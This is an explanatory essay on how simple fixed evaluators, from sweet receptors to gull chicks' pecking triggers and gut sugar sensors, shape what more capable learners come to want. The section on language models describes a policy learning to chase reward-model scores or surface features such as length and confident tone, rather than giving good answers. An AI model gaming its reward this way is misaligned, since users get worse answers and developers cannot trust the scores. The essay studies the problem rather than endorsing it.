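# How crude fixed evaluators come to reward abstract concepts in smarter learners

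## The problem of a simple judge and a learner that understands more

The tongue has a receptor that detects sugar, but people also want the respect of others, which no receptor detects. To notice that a colleague thinks well of him, a man has to know what a colleague is, follow what she said and work out what she meant, which takes years of learning. The wish for respect still seems to be very widespread. The review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) found signs of it across cultures, ages and personalities, and concluded that it does not simply derive from a need to belong.

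The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever remarked in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the human desire for respect is hard to explain. A liking for sugar is easier to explain, because genes can build a chemical detector and connect it to the brain's reward circuits. Neuroscience, psychology and machine learning share the broader problem of how a simple, mostly fixed mechanism that scores events as good or bad can shape the goals of a learning system that comes to understand far more than the mechanism can detect.

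### Terms

A three-year-old's father sometimes buys her a sweet bun at a bakery. When sugar reaches her tongue, circuits present since birth register it as good. Those circuits and the receptor that feeds them are an *evaluator*, the part of a system that scores what happens as good or bad. The *learner* is the part that builds knowledge from experience and changes her behaviour in response to the scores. A score that the evaluator gives without any learning, as it did for the first sweet thing she tasted, is a *primary reward*. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, links the term to innate drives in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), a chapter of the online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He contrasts these drives with explicit goals like getting out of debt, which also require learned ideas.

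Before long the bakery door pleases the child too, even though she has tasted nothing sweet at that point and the sweetness evaluator has given no score. The door pleases her because its *learned value* has risen, which is the learner's own estimate of how much reward a situation, object or idea leads to. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) distinguish reward, which indicates what is good immediately, from value, which indicates what is good in the long run. In symbols, the value of a situation s is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it, V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], though many versions give distant rewards less weight. Suppose a bun scores ten points and each street walked subtracts one. The bakery door then has a value of ten and the child's front step, five streets away, has a value of five, although neither place has ever earned her a point by itself.

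She also acquires a *world model*, a picture of how things are and what follows from what. For example, she learns that the shop sells buns, that it closes on Mondays, and that her father gives in more easily when he is not in a hurry. Her *policy* determines what she does in each situation, for example that she tugs at his sleeve on the right corner. In AI work, "policy" commonly refers to the whole model being trained.

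Sweetness matters to the body mainly because sweet food tends to be rich in energy. *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the sweet receptor system as one that evolved to favour energy-dense food. The mouth cannot measure the energy a bun will yield hours later, but it can detect sugar at once. Sweetness is therefore a *proxy*, an easily detected signal that stands in for something important that the evaluator cannot detect directly. Energy is in turn only a means to survival and reproduction. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on Byrnes's work explains that brains do not reward those two directly because the signal would arrive too late. An animal that learned only from its own death or its failure to mate would have no time left to use the lesson. Brains instead have inborn rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration.

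An evaluator is *crude* if it has few inputs, is unaffected by context, and changes little or not at all during the learner's life. The sweet receptor is an example. It responds to a bun in the same way whether the father paid for it or the child stole it. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (Cornut, Belloir and colleagues, 2026) describes how this one receptor, made of two joined proteins, responds to sugars, to saccharin and other synthetic sweeteners, and to a few plant proteins. Even heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, tastes sweet to people.

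Real evaluators differ somewhat from this description. According to the review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, sweet taste is rewarding when the body needs nutrients, so the reward depends partly on hunger. *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice* (2023) notes that newborn babies suck their lips at sweet solutions and grimace at bitter ones before any learning, but that later experience can alter such preferences. Part of that change may well be in the learner, since a food that once made someone ill can acquire a bad learned value while the receptor still responds to it as before. According to an essay in *Asterisk*, the inborn circuits also have some plasticity, though much less than the cortex. The essay also stresses that there are many kinds of inborn signal, so an animal may have a great many detectors even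 though each one is crude.

### What genes can and cannot specify

Evolution stopped at detectors of this kind partly because the genome has limited room. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the size of the human genome with that of a full wiring list for the brain. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides and can hold no more than about a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each. Specifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ candidates takes log₂ 10¹¹, or roughly 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is around a million times the genome's total capacity. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, made a similar estimate for the cortex alone and found a gap of five to six orders of magnitude.

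This gap exists only for large brains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a complete table of their connections would take at most about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds some 200 million bits, so it could in principle list every connection. Human genes instead have to carry rules for growing and wiring a brain, a constraint Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

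These figures show that genes have too little room to spell out the fine detail of a human cortex, which development and experience have to supply. But a single detector, even a complicated one, needs far fewer than 10¹⁵ bits. Zador uses the calculation while defending inborn ability. Spiders hunt from birth and a colt walks within hours, and compact wiring rules have to account for both. Nor is the size of a genome a hard limit, since the marbled lungfish has one more than forty times larger than the human one.

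The more serious obstacle to an inborn respect detector is that the genome is complete at conception, while the concept of respect forms years later, in whichever neurons happen to learn it. Byrnes gives a simpler example. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field is often a diving bird, and mice seem to have an inborn circuit that detects such shapes and directly makes them flee. The detector could not be in the visual cortex because, on Byrnes's account, the cortex starts out more or less random and learns its patterns from visual input. It may learn a pattern for expanding dark shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will hold that pattern, so it can't connect the escape circuit to them. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have two visual systems, a learned one in the cortex and a mostly inborn one in a midbrain structure called the superior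 colliculus.

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, frames the problem as one of location. The cells that carry signals out of the retina sit in a predictable place, so genes can build a detector for cute faces on top of them and connect it to reward, but the thought that someone else has higher status has no predictable place. Turner came to the argument through AI. Before training starts, an engineer who wants a machine to value trees cannot write code that will find and read the machine's future concept of a tree. Genes are in much the same position with a brain that has not yet learned anything.

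Turner considers the objection that brains resemble one another, so if the concept of a person always formed in roughly the same place, genes could target that place. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a markedly different layout of functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual location would miss the concept in their brains, and their concern for other people should be weaker as a result, which Turner does not believe it is. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some other way to reach the concept at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with a colleague, and later lowered it to 3. These are personal estimates, and the reply about blindness counts against fixed locations but does not rule out every other route.

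The writers also disagree over how much of the brain starts out blank. Byrnes holds that more than 90 per cent of it by volume learns from scratch, whereas Zador emphasises highly structured connections at birth. Turner points out that genes may lack access to human values even if the cortex does not learn from scratch. The disagreement matters less here than one might expect, because the argument requires only that a given concept form after birth at a place the genome does not determine. That is hard to dispute for "debt" or "colleague", but the argument is much weaker for a face or a parent's touch, because genes can build detectors for the sensory cues those things provide.

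*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), a later chapter of Byrnes's series, gives an example of what remains unexplained. An acquaintance makes a political remark implying that she thinks the listener is stupid, and he feels stung. A pattern of active neurons in his cortex represents her, the remark and the implication. If the sting comes from an inborn circuit, that particular pattern must somehow have triggered the circuit. *Grounding* means connecting an inborn reaction or reward to the right concept in a world model that formed later.

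The wish for respect might be learned in the way the love of money is, but that would not remove the problem of grounding it. Learning needs something to score the early encounters from which the wish grows, and whatever scores them at that stage cannot recognise respect. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* (2020) distinguishes primary rewards, such as food and a mother's touch, from rewards that gain their appeal by association, such as money and a Facebook thumbs-up. Some of the wish for respect surely arises by association. Byrnes doubts that all of it does, because small children crave admiration when nothing else in their lives depends on it, and an adult would be more pleased by the secret esteem of a film star than by that of an obscure official better placed to help. These everyday observations do not settle the matter, since a learned value can spread well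 beyond the benefits that first produced it.

### What the learner may come to want

Suppose the child has now eaten many buns. She steers her father towards the bakery whenever she can, so the training has worked. But her behaviour does not show what she wants, because the shop, the sweetness and the nourishment have always come together.

She may want the signal itself, sweetness and the high score that follows it, from any source. A drink with saccharin would then satisfy her as well as a bun, and a *superstimulus*, an artificial or exaggerated signal that the evaluator scores above the natural thing, would satisfy her more. If such a learner found a way to trigger the score directly, without any food, she would have a reason to use it.

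Or she may want the things that predict the signal, such as the shop, the paper bag and the Saturday walk. This is different from wanting sweetness, because she asks for the walk even when the baker has sold out. As an adult, she may still be fond of the shop long after she has lost her taste for buns.

Finally, she may come to want what the signal stood for. A three-year-old can hardly do this because she has no concept of nourishment, but an adult who chooses plain porridge over a diet drink before a long day's walk is acting on that concept, even though the drink tastes better to her. The learner has gone beyond the evaluator, which has no input for detecting nourishment and scores the porridge lower.

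In practice, wanting the signal's predictors can overlap with wanting the thing the signal stood for. Nourishing food is a fair predictor of sweetness, so a learner that values good predictors might attach some value to nourishing food. It will attach more to a better predictor, such as the word "sugar" on a packet. The same three possibilities apply to respect. A person who wants the signal enjoys praise even when he knows it is false, a person who wants its predictors collects titles, and a person who wants good standing is unhappy to find out that the praise was insincere. Most people probably have some of each. The proportions can be seen only in situations where the signal, its predictors and the thing it stood for don't occur together, and a learner may meet few of these while it is still learning.

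### The same arrangement in language models

Developers of language models set up something similar on purpose. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, and learns a great deal about the world before anything scores its answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to reproduce these choices. It gives each answer to a question a single number, r. Developers usually model the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores then mean even odds, and a lead of two points means a probability of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

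The language model, now called the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model is the evaluator, the policy is the learner, and the human raters' approval is a proxy for the quality of the answer. The parallel with the tongue is loose in places, because a reward model reads whole passages, is itself learned, and can be retrained. But it commonly stays fixed while the policy trains against it, and its scores rest on a limited number of human comparisons. The policy may also contain information about whether an answer is true that neither the raters nor the reward model had. If its scores rise, it may have learned to seek high scores, to produce features that tend to go with them, such as length and a confident tone,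 or to give good answers. A developer cannot tell which from the scores alone.

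## Inborn triggers and the exaggerated signals that beat them, 1930s to 1960s

From the 1930s, the early ethologists, biologists who studied the inborn behaviour of animals, showed fish, birds and insects crude models of mates, rivals and parents. Models made with materials such as cardboard and paint let them separate a signal from the thing it stands for, which seldom happens in nature. The Austrian Konrad Lorenz developed much of the theory, and the Dutchman Niko Tinbergen ran many of the experiments.

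### A few features are enough

In spring a male three-spined stickleback turns red underneath and attacks other males that enter his territory. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes placing models in more than twenty occupied territories. Residents attacked crude models with red undersides far more fiercely than lifelike models without red. Red on the back was much less effective at provoking attacks than red on the belly. A male raised alone reacted the same way before he had ever seen another stickleback.

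Tinbergen called such features *sign stimuli*, and called the part of the nervous system that links them to a particular response the *innate releasing mechanism*. Lorenz used *releaser* only for a structure or movement that evolved purely to send sign stimuli to members of the same species. The stickleback's belly is a releaser, but a silvery flash that sets off a pike's hunting is only a sign stimulus, because small fish did not evolve their shine to attract pike.

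The animal's senses take in much more than the mechanism uses. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any colour with equal vigour, which for a time led Tinbergen to think the species was colour-blind, but they prefer yellow and blue when they look for flowers. Some sign stimuli involve relations between parts. Nestling thrushes gape towards a parent's head, and when a model had both a one-centimetre and a three-centimetre "head", they chose the smaller one if the body was small and the larger one if the body was large.

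A releasing mechanism triggers an action, such as an attack, whereas an evaluator only gives a score. But both begin with a detector, and one that responds to a painted stick as it would to a rival or a parent will do so whether its output goes to muscles or to reward circuits.

Several sign stimuli usually act together. A grayling male responds best to a dark, fluttering model close by. Tinbergen found that painting a pale, gliding model dark improved the response as much as making it flutter, as though the effects of the features were added together. The ethologist Alfred Seitz had found the same in a cichlid fish, and Tinbergen translated Seitz's name for it as the rule of heterogeneous summation. In its simplest form, the strength of the response is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where each x is the strength of one feature and each w is its weight. The sum has no term for whether the features belong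 to a real animal, so an object with two or three very strong features can get a stronger response than a real animal whose features are all moderate.

### The herring gull's red spot

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. Chicks peck at the spot, and the parent brings up food. In 1937 the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered chicks two stuffed heads, one with its spot painted yellow. By Tinbergen's account, two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the painted one. Tinbergen thought this proved the spot mattered, but wanted someone to try other colours.

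Tinbergen tested chicks himself in 1947, using cardboard heads with red, black, blue, white or yellow spots. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out that the data he published in 1948 show more pecks at black than at red, although the textbook version says the chicks preferred red. Tinbergen later blamed a mistake in his method. He had shown the red-spotted head much more often than the others, and he supposed that the chicks had grown used to it and lost interest.

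According to John Whitfield's 2009 news story for *Nature*, reproduced in Talpa's *The red spot*, Tinbergen then compared red and black alone, showing each equally often, and red drew more pecks. He used that result to calculate a correction factor for the earlier data. He explained the correction at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the adjusted figures as if they were the original ones. By 1955, in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, an article for Dutch naturalists, he was citing the 1948 paper for the observation that chicks peck at all red objects.

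The discrepancy was discovered because Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. The biologist Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate noticed the mismatch and began discussing it in lectures, and that some of his students proposed repeating the experiment. They and their colleagues repeated it in two ways. When they showed red more often than the other colours, as Tinbergen had done, red again did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order as before. Chicks' interest in the red-spotted head also fell disproportionately when they saw it more often.

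So Tinbergen guessed right, although he had described an experiment he never carried out. Other work supports a preference for red. Collias and Collias (1957), in *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*, counted 2,105 pecks at red bills against 492 at green ones, and 895 against 60 when the alternative was white. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, found that the chicks chose red over green at every brightness tested. The evidence that chicks prefer red to black is weaker, and a chick's preference need not match its parent's bill. Arctic terns have plain red bills, yet *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that their chicks pecked more at a bill with a black tip.

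### The striped rod

In 1950 Tinbergen and his co-worker A. C. Perdeck reported that herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, narrow bill than at a normal one, and most of all at a thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed end. The rod looked very little like a gull. It became the standard example of a superstimulus, though Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the differences in pecking statistically.

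Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm, off Cardiff. The chicks had hatched in an incubator and never met a parent. Among 31 chicks, the rod drew 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds and a flat model of an adult's head drew 17.1. Ross-Smith then tested 22 other chicks with the ordinary head, the rod, and four heads that each had one feature of the rod.

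| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 | – |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's gain of 10.5, as the summation rule predicts. The agreement is partly luck, because each gain has a standard error of about 1.4 pecks, and only the stripes produced a clear improvement by themselves. Most of the rod's advantage came from these stripes, which no gull in this group of species has on its bill.

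In a further test, most of the models had at least three of the rod's features, and the ordinary head now drew 20.1 pecks against 22.0 for the rod, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ross-Smith suggests that so many attractive models had raised the chicks' general rate of pecking. A long, thin, red bill without stripes drew only 14.1 pecks, fewer than the ordinary head, which would not be expected if the effects of the features simply added up.

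A test on another species had already shown that responses to the separate parts of a stimulus don't always add up to the response to the whole. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman recorded 19.2 pecks a minute at a whole head, 7.1 at a bill alone and 1.1 at a head with no bill. The whole head therefore drew more than twice as many pecks as the two parts combined. Laughing gull chicks also pecked less at a long, thin bill (20.7 pecks a minute) than at a normal one (26.8), so an exaggeration that strengthens the response in one species may not do so in its relatives.

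In Ross-Smith's tests, exaggerating a feature strengthened the chicks' response only up to a point. Rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick drew about 18.6 pecks, while a 1-millimetre rod drew 13.3 and a 12-millimetre rod drew 15.7.

### What experience changes

Lorenz and Tinbergen emphasised what an animal can do without learning. In *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969), Hailman used the feeding behaviour of gull chicks to argue that an instinct is not fully developed at birth and that experience strongly affects how it develops.

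Ross-Smith's results fit this view. Among chicks that had spent time with their parents, the lightest, which were probably the youngest, readily pecked at flat cardboard heads. Heavier chicks pecked less at cardboard and more at solid models and real heads. Age alone does not seem to make chicks more discriminating. In the incubator-hatched group, which had no parents to learn from, older chicks pecked faster at everything, and their pecking rate rose most for the striped rod.

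Among Seitz's cichlids, a male that had grown up alone would court a silvery ball, while males with ordinary experience never courted any model, however accurate. But the isolated male and the normal males fought in response to the same simple features, so experience had refined courtship but not fighting. A rough trigger is good enough for a gull chick to start with, because the long red thing above it in the nest is nearly always a parent with food, and the chick can learn the parent's other features while it eats.

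### Why exaggeration works

Natural selection can shape a detector only over the range of things an animal's ancestors met. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, tested how gulls respond outside that range by swapping their eggs for dummies. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes about two hundred painted dummies, plus square and giant eggs. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers and greylag geese among the birds that respond more strongly to eggs of some unnatural size or colour than to their own.

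Suppose, with invented figures, that every egg in a species' history was between 65 and 75 millimetres long, and that larger eggs were more likely to hatch. One possible detector scores longer eggs higher, without limit. Another gives scores that rise up to 75 millimetres and then fall. The two give the same scores to every egg an ancestor sat on, so selection would not favour the second. But an egg of 120 millimetres would get the highest score ever from the first detector and a very low one from the second. Similarly, a reward model's training comparisons do not test how it scores kinds of answer they leave out.

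This explains why a response to something new can be wrong, but not why it is so often too strong. An unconstrained response might just as well collapse. Research on learning offers a reason. In 1937 the American psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed that rewarding an animal for responding to one stimulus also builds a tendency to respond to similar stimuli, which fades as the resemblance weakens. Withholding reward for another stimulus builds an inhibition that spreads and fades in the same way. The strength of the animal's response to any stimulus is the tendency to respond minus the inhibition.

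Take a pigeon that gets food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, and nothing for pecking at one of 560. Let both curves be bell-shaped with a width (standard deviation) of 15 nanometres, and let the inhibition be 0.7 times as high as the excitation. At wavelength x the net response is

R(x) = e^(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.7 e^(−(x − 560)²/450),

where 450 is twice the square of 15.

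| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 543 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 550 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 560 (unrewarded) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The pigeon responds most strongly to light near 543 nanometres, which never brought food. Excitation is almost flat around its peak at 550, so a small move away from 550 reduces it only slightly. The same move away from 560 reduces inhibition much more, because the inhibition curve is steep there. The net response peaks where the two curves have equal slopes. Psychologists call this displacement of the strongest response *peak shift*.

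H. M. Hanson tested the idea in 1959 by giving pigeons food for pecking at a 550-nanometre light but not at a light of somewhat longer wavelength. These birds pecked most at around 540 nanometres, whereas pigeons trained on 550 alone pecked most at 550. Spence's account explains the direction of this shift but not the height of the new peak. Subtraction can only lower a response, yet Hanson's birds pecked much faster at their new peak than the comparison birds did at 550.

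A newly hatched gull has had no such training, but its ancestors went through something similar. Chicks went hungry if they pecked at grass and stones instead of bills, so selection could have shifted the preferred stimulus away from whatever most resembled a useless object. Ross-Smith reports that Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist regard peak shift and inborn superstimuli as essentially one phenomenon, while other researchers place them on a continuum based on how much learning is involved.

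In 1993, Enquist and Anthony Arak used simulated neural networks, simple webs of adjustable connections that came to tell one set of patterns from others. The networks preferred patterns that went further in one direction than those that had shaped them. When the signals could evolve too, they became exaggerated, even though this added no useful information. The models don't need the separate hills of excitation and inhibition in Spence's theory, because the connections that recognise patterns also produce the bias. They show that a simple recognition system can produce superstimuli as a by-product, but they cannot show that a gull's preference arose this way.

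### Whether the preference has a use

Tinbergen and Perdeck had a different explanation for the rod. A chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and its spot looks long, so the rod might resemble what the chick sees at its first meal. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of an adult's head, which drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view. The idea also doesn't explain the white stripes. Chicks of some species whose parents have no red spot also prefer exaggerated models.

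Ross-Smith found more support for a link with food. Parent gulls bring newly hatched chicks soft prey, including reddish ragworms with segmented bodies, and the chicks preferred food items that were striped, red or thin. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks peeped at model heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, as if they took the rods for food and the heads for parents. Chicks liked three stripes as much as stripes along the whole length, which is a problem for the food explanation because a worm has many segments. Ross-Smith answers that worms arrive in a tangled mass with only a few segments visible, but accepts that the preference could still be a by-product of the nervous system.

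If the food explanation is right, the rod is a poor example of a bill detector overshooting, because it would be exciting a worm detector instead. It would still be a false signal, since the rod Ross-Smith used was an inedible painted knitting needle.

An inborn preference can also change the signal it responds to. Females of several fish species prefer red mates even where the males are not red, possibly because red also marks nutritious food. Ferns and Ross-Smith (2009) propose that patterned bills in gulls evolved to focus the pecking of chicks that are small compared with their parents. The pigment in the red spot on a gull's bill comes from the diet, and the spot's size and colour vary with the bird's health, so a preference for a larger, redder spot could lead a gull to a better mate, as long as sickly birds cannot produce one.

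### Proxy capture in the wild

Problems arise when something produces the signal without the thing it normally indicates. In *proxy capture*, the signal, or proxy, draws behaviour at the expense of what it stood for. For example, reed warblers feed a young cuckoo after it has pushed their own eggs or chicks out of the nest, so all the food they bring goes to a bird that carries none of their genes.

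A cuckoo chick gets its hosts to feed it with its voice as well as its huge, bright gape, which biologists had long regarded as a superstimulus. It calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. In the 1990s Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, roughly the size of a cuckoo, into reed warblers' nests, and the warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers brought as much as they would bring a cuckoo.

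Reed warblers appear to judge how much food to bring from the area of open gape they see and the rate of calling they hear. A single cuckoo chick shows less gape than a full brood but compensates with extra calls, much as fluttering compensated for the pale colour of Tinbergen's paper butterfly. Noble and colleagues reported in 1999 that the red gape was not a superstimulus for three common hosts. The cuckoo is therefore better described as imitating a whole brood than as an exaggerated version of one chick. The warblers' rule works well for their own young, but they apply it without checking whether the chick is theirs.

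In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a false mating signal that nobody had designed and that benefited nothing. Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* fly in search of the larger, flightless females, which are brown, shiny and dimpled. Gwynne and Rentz saw males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles by a roadside in Western Australia. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that caught the light. The researchers set out four bottles on open ground, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, they saw six males mount the bottles. The males stayed until someone removed them, even one that ants were attacking.

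In this short field observation, Gwynne and Rentz showed that males would persist with an object that could never produce offspring, which is enough for proxy capture. A male that spends the day on a bottle gets no signal that anything is wrong, because the features that attracted him are still present. Gwynne and Rentz did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a live female, so they did not show that the bottle was the stronger attraction.

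## How sweetness passes its value to flavours, tokens and plans, 1930s to 2020s

The ethologists' models worked because they shared some feature with things an animal's ancestors had met. A learner can also come to work for an object unlike anything its ancestors met, such as a poker chip. In the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology to use a slot machine that released food when they inserted a chip, according to a 1947 account in the magazine Natural History. The animals came to value the chips. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's 1936 report, among others, as evidence that chimpanzees can connect a token with the value of a food and respond to both in similar ways.

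Psychologists call a token that gains its appeal in this way a *conditioned* or *secondary* reinforcer. Some writers took the chimpanzees' behaviour as a sign of higher mental processes and saw the chip as a symbol. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner disagreed. On the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* page, he recalls training a rat to behave in much the same way to show that ordinary conditioning could explain the behaviour.

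### Learning from errors in prediction

*Temporal-difference learning*, a method that Richard Sutton set out in 1988, shows how a chip could gain its appeal without any grasp of symbols. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the value of each situation. Whenever one situation leads to another, the learner works out how far the old estimate was off:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any primary reward received along the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the *prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

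V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a chimpanzee presses a lever, gets a token and exchanges it for a grape, which gives a primary reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.5 and all initial values be zero.

| Trial | Error at the lever | Lever's new value | Error at the token | Token's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
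| 4 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first trial, the lever leads to a token whose value is still zero, so the lever's value stays at zero. The token then leads to the grape, and the token's value rises by half of the error, to 0.5. On the second trial, the lever leads to a token worth 0.5, so the lever's error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and its value rises by half of that, to 0.225. The lever ends up worth 0.9, even though it never produces a grape directly. An action ten steps before the token would end up worth about 0.35.

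If the slot machine runs out of grapes, the values fall in the same order. On the first trial without a grape, the error at the token is −1 and the token's value falls to 0.5, while the lever's stays at 0.9. On the second, the lever's value falls to 0.675. After enough such trials both values return to zero, so in this model a token stays valuable only if it leads to a primary reward at least sometimes.

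The error can also train the policy. If pressing the lever produces a positive error, the learner becomes more likely to press it again.

This kind of learning, which researchers call *model-free*, requires the animal to go through each step, usually many times. A learner with a world model can also value a plan it has never tried, by working out where each step would lead. If a chimpanzee knows that only a closed door separates it from a pile of tokens, it can value opening the door before it has ever done so. Planning, or *model-based* evaluation, also adjusts faster. An animal that sees someone unplug the slot machine can drop its plan at once, whereas a stored value would fall only after several disappointments. Both methods still depend on the same evaluator, because the learner values a plan only by the rewards it expects the plan to bring.

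### Dopamine

In 1993 Wolfram Schultz and two colleagues reported recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. After a monkey had learned that a tone came before a squirt of juice, the neurons responded to the tone and not to the juice. This did not fit researchers' earlier idea that dopamine release might reflect pleasure, such as a thirsty monkey's pleasure at the juice.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that these cells signal errors in the prediction of reward. Unexpected juice makes the cells fire in a burst, as a positive error should. Juice that the monkey fully expects causes little change. If expected juice fails to arrive, firing drops below its resting rate at about the moment the juice was due, as a negative error should.

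Twenty-five years later, Peter Dayan reviewed the idea in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) and found substantial evidence that at least some dopamine neurons signal this error. In the table above, the error is largest at the token on the first trial and at the lever soon afterwards. In a longer chain, it should move back step by step from the reward towards the earliest signal, but Dayan notes that experimenters had found this movement hard to observe until shortly before his review.

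### The tongue and the gut

Sweetness is the best-studied source of r. *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020) describes the pathway from the sweet receptors to the brain as hard-wired. Some artificial sweeteners bind to those receptors far more strongly than sugar does. If the tongue were the only evaluator, a mouse that at first liked sugar and a sweetener equally should continue to do so.

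Tan and colleagues gave mice a bottle of glucose and a bottle of the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice found equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both at similar rates. Their preference shifted sharply within a day, and after 48 hours they drank almost exclusively from the glucose bottle.

Mice came to prefer sugar solutions even when they could not taste the sweetness. *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) showed this in mice without TRPM5, a protein that cells need to pass on a sweet taste. Drinking sugar also released dopamine in these mice's ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward. Tan and colleagues found the same switch from sweetener to sugar in mice without TRPM5 and in mice without the sweet receptor itself.

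Tan and colleagues traced the preference for sugar over sweetener to a second detector, in the intestine. Sugar there activates part of the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brainstem, and the nerve activates a group of brainstem cells that barely respond to sweetener. When the researchers silenced those cells with a toxin, the mice kept their inborn attraction to sweetness and still chose either sweet solution over water, but they didn't learn to prefer sugar and drank just as much sweetener.

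The researchers also did the reverse, creating a preference artificially. They made a similar group of cells sensitive to a drug, then offered the mice cherry and grape drinks, one sweeter than the other. The less sweet drink made up 18 per cent of what the mice drank at first, and 61 per cent after two days with the drug added to it. In ordinary mice, whose cells did not respond to the drug, the share only rose from 19 to 21 per cent. A signal that normally follows sugar had made a flavour attractive without any sugar.

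The gut signal, like taste, is a proxy for energy. De Araujo and colleagues attributed the preference of their taste-blind mice to calories alone, but Tan and colleagues found evidence against this. When they gave mice a glucose look-alike that the body cannot burn, the mice came to prefer it to sweetener, just as they preferred glucose. Fructose, which does contain energy, did not activate the glucose-sensitive nerve cells or create a preference. The gut's detector appears to depend on a protein that carries glucose and a few similar molecules across the intestinal wall. The gut signal is harder to fool than the tongue because the molecule has to reach the place where the body absorbs sugar.

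The route from gut to brain is still partly unclear. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, cites several studies in which animals whose vagus nerve had been cut below the diaphragm still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose. However, *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) supports a role for specialised cells in the gut lining that connect to the nerve. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) found that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that fat also drives consumption through signals from the gut.

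Most of this evidence comes from rodents. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the evidence does not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

### An early guess and a later correction

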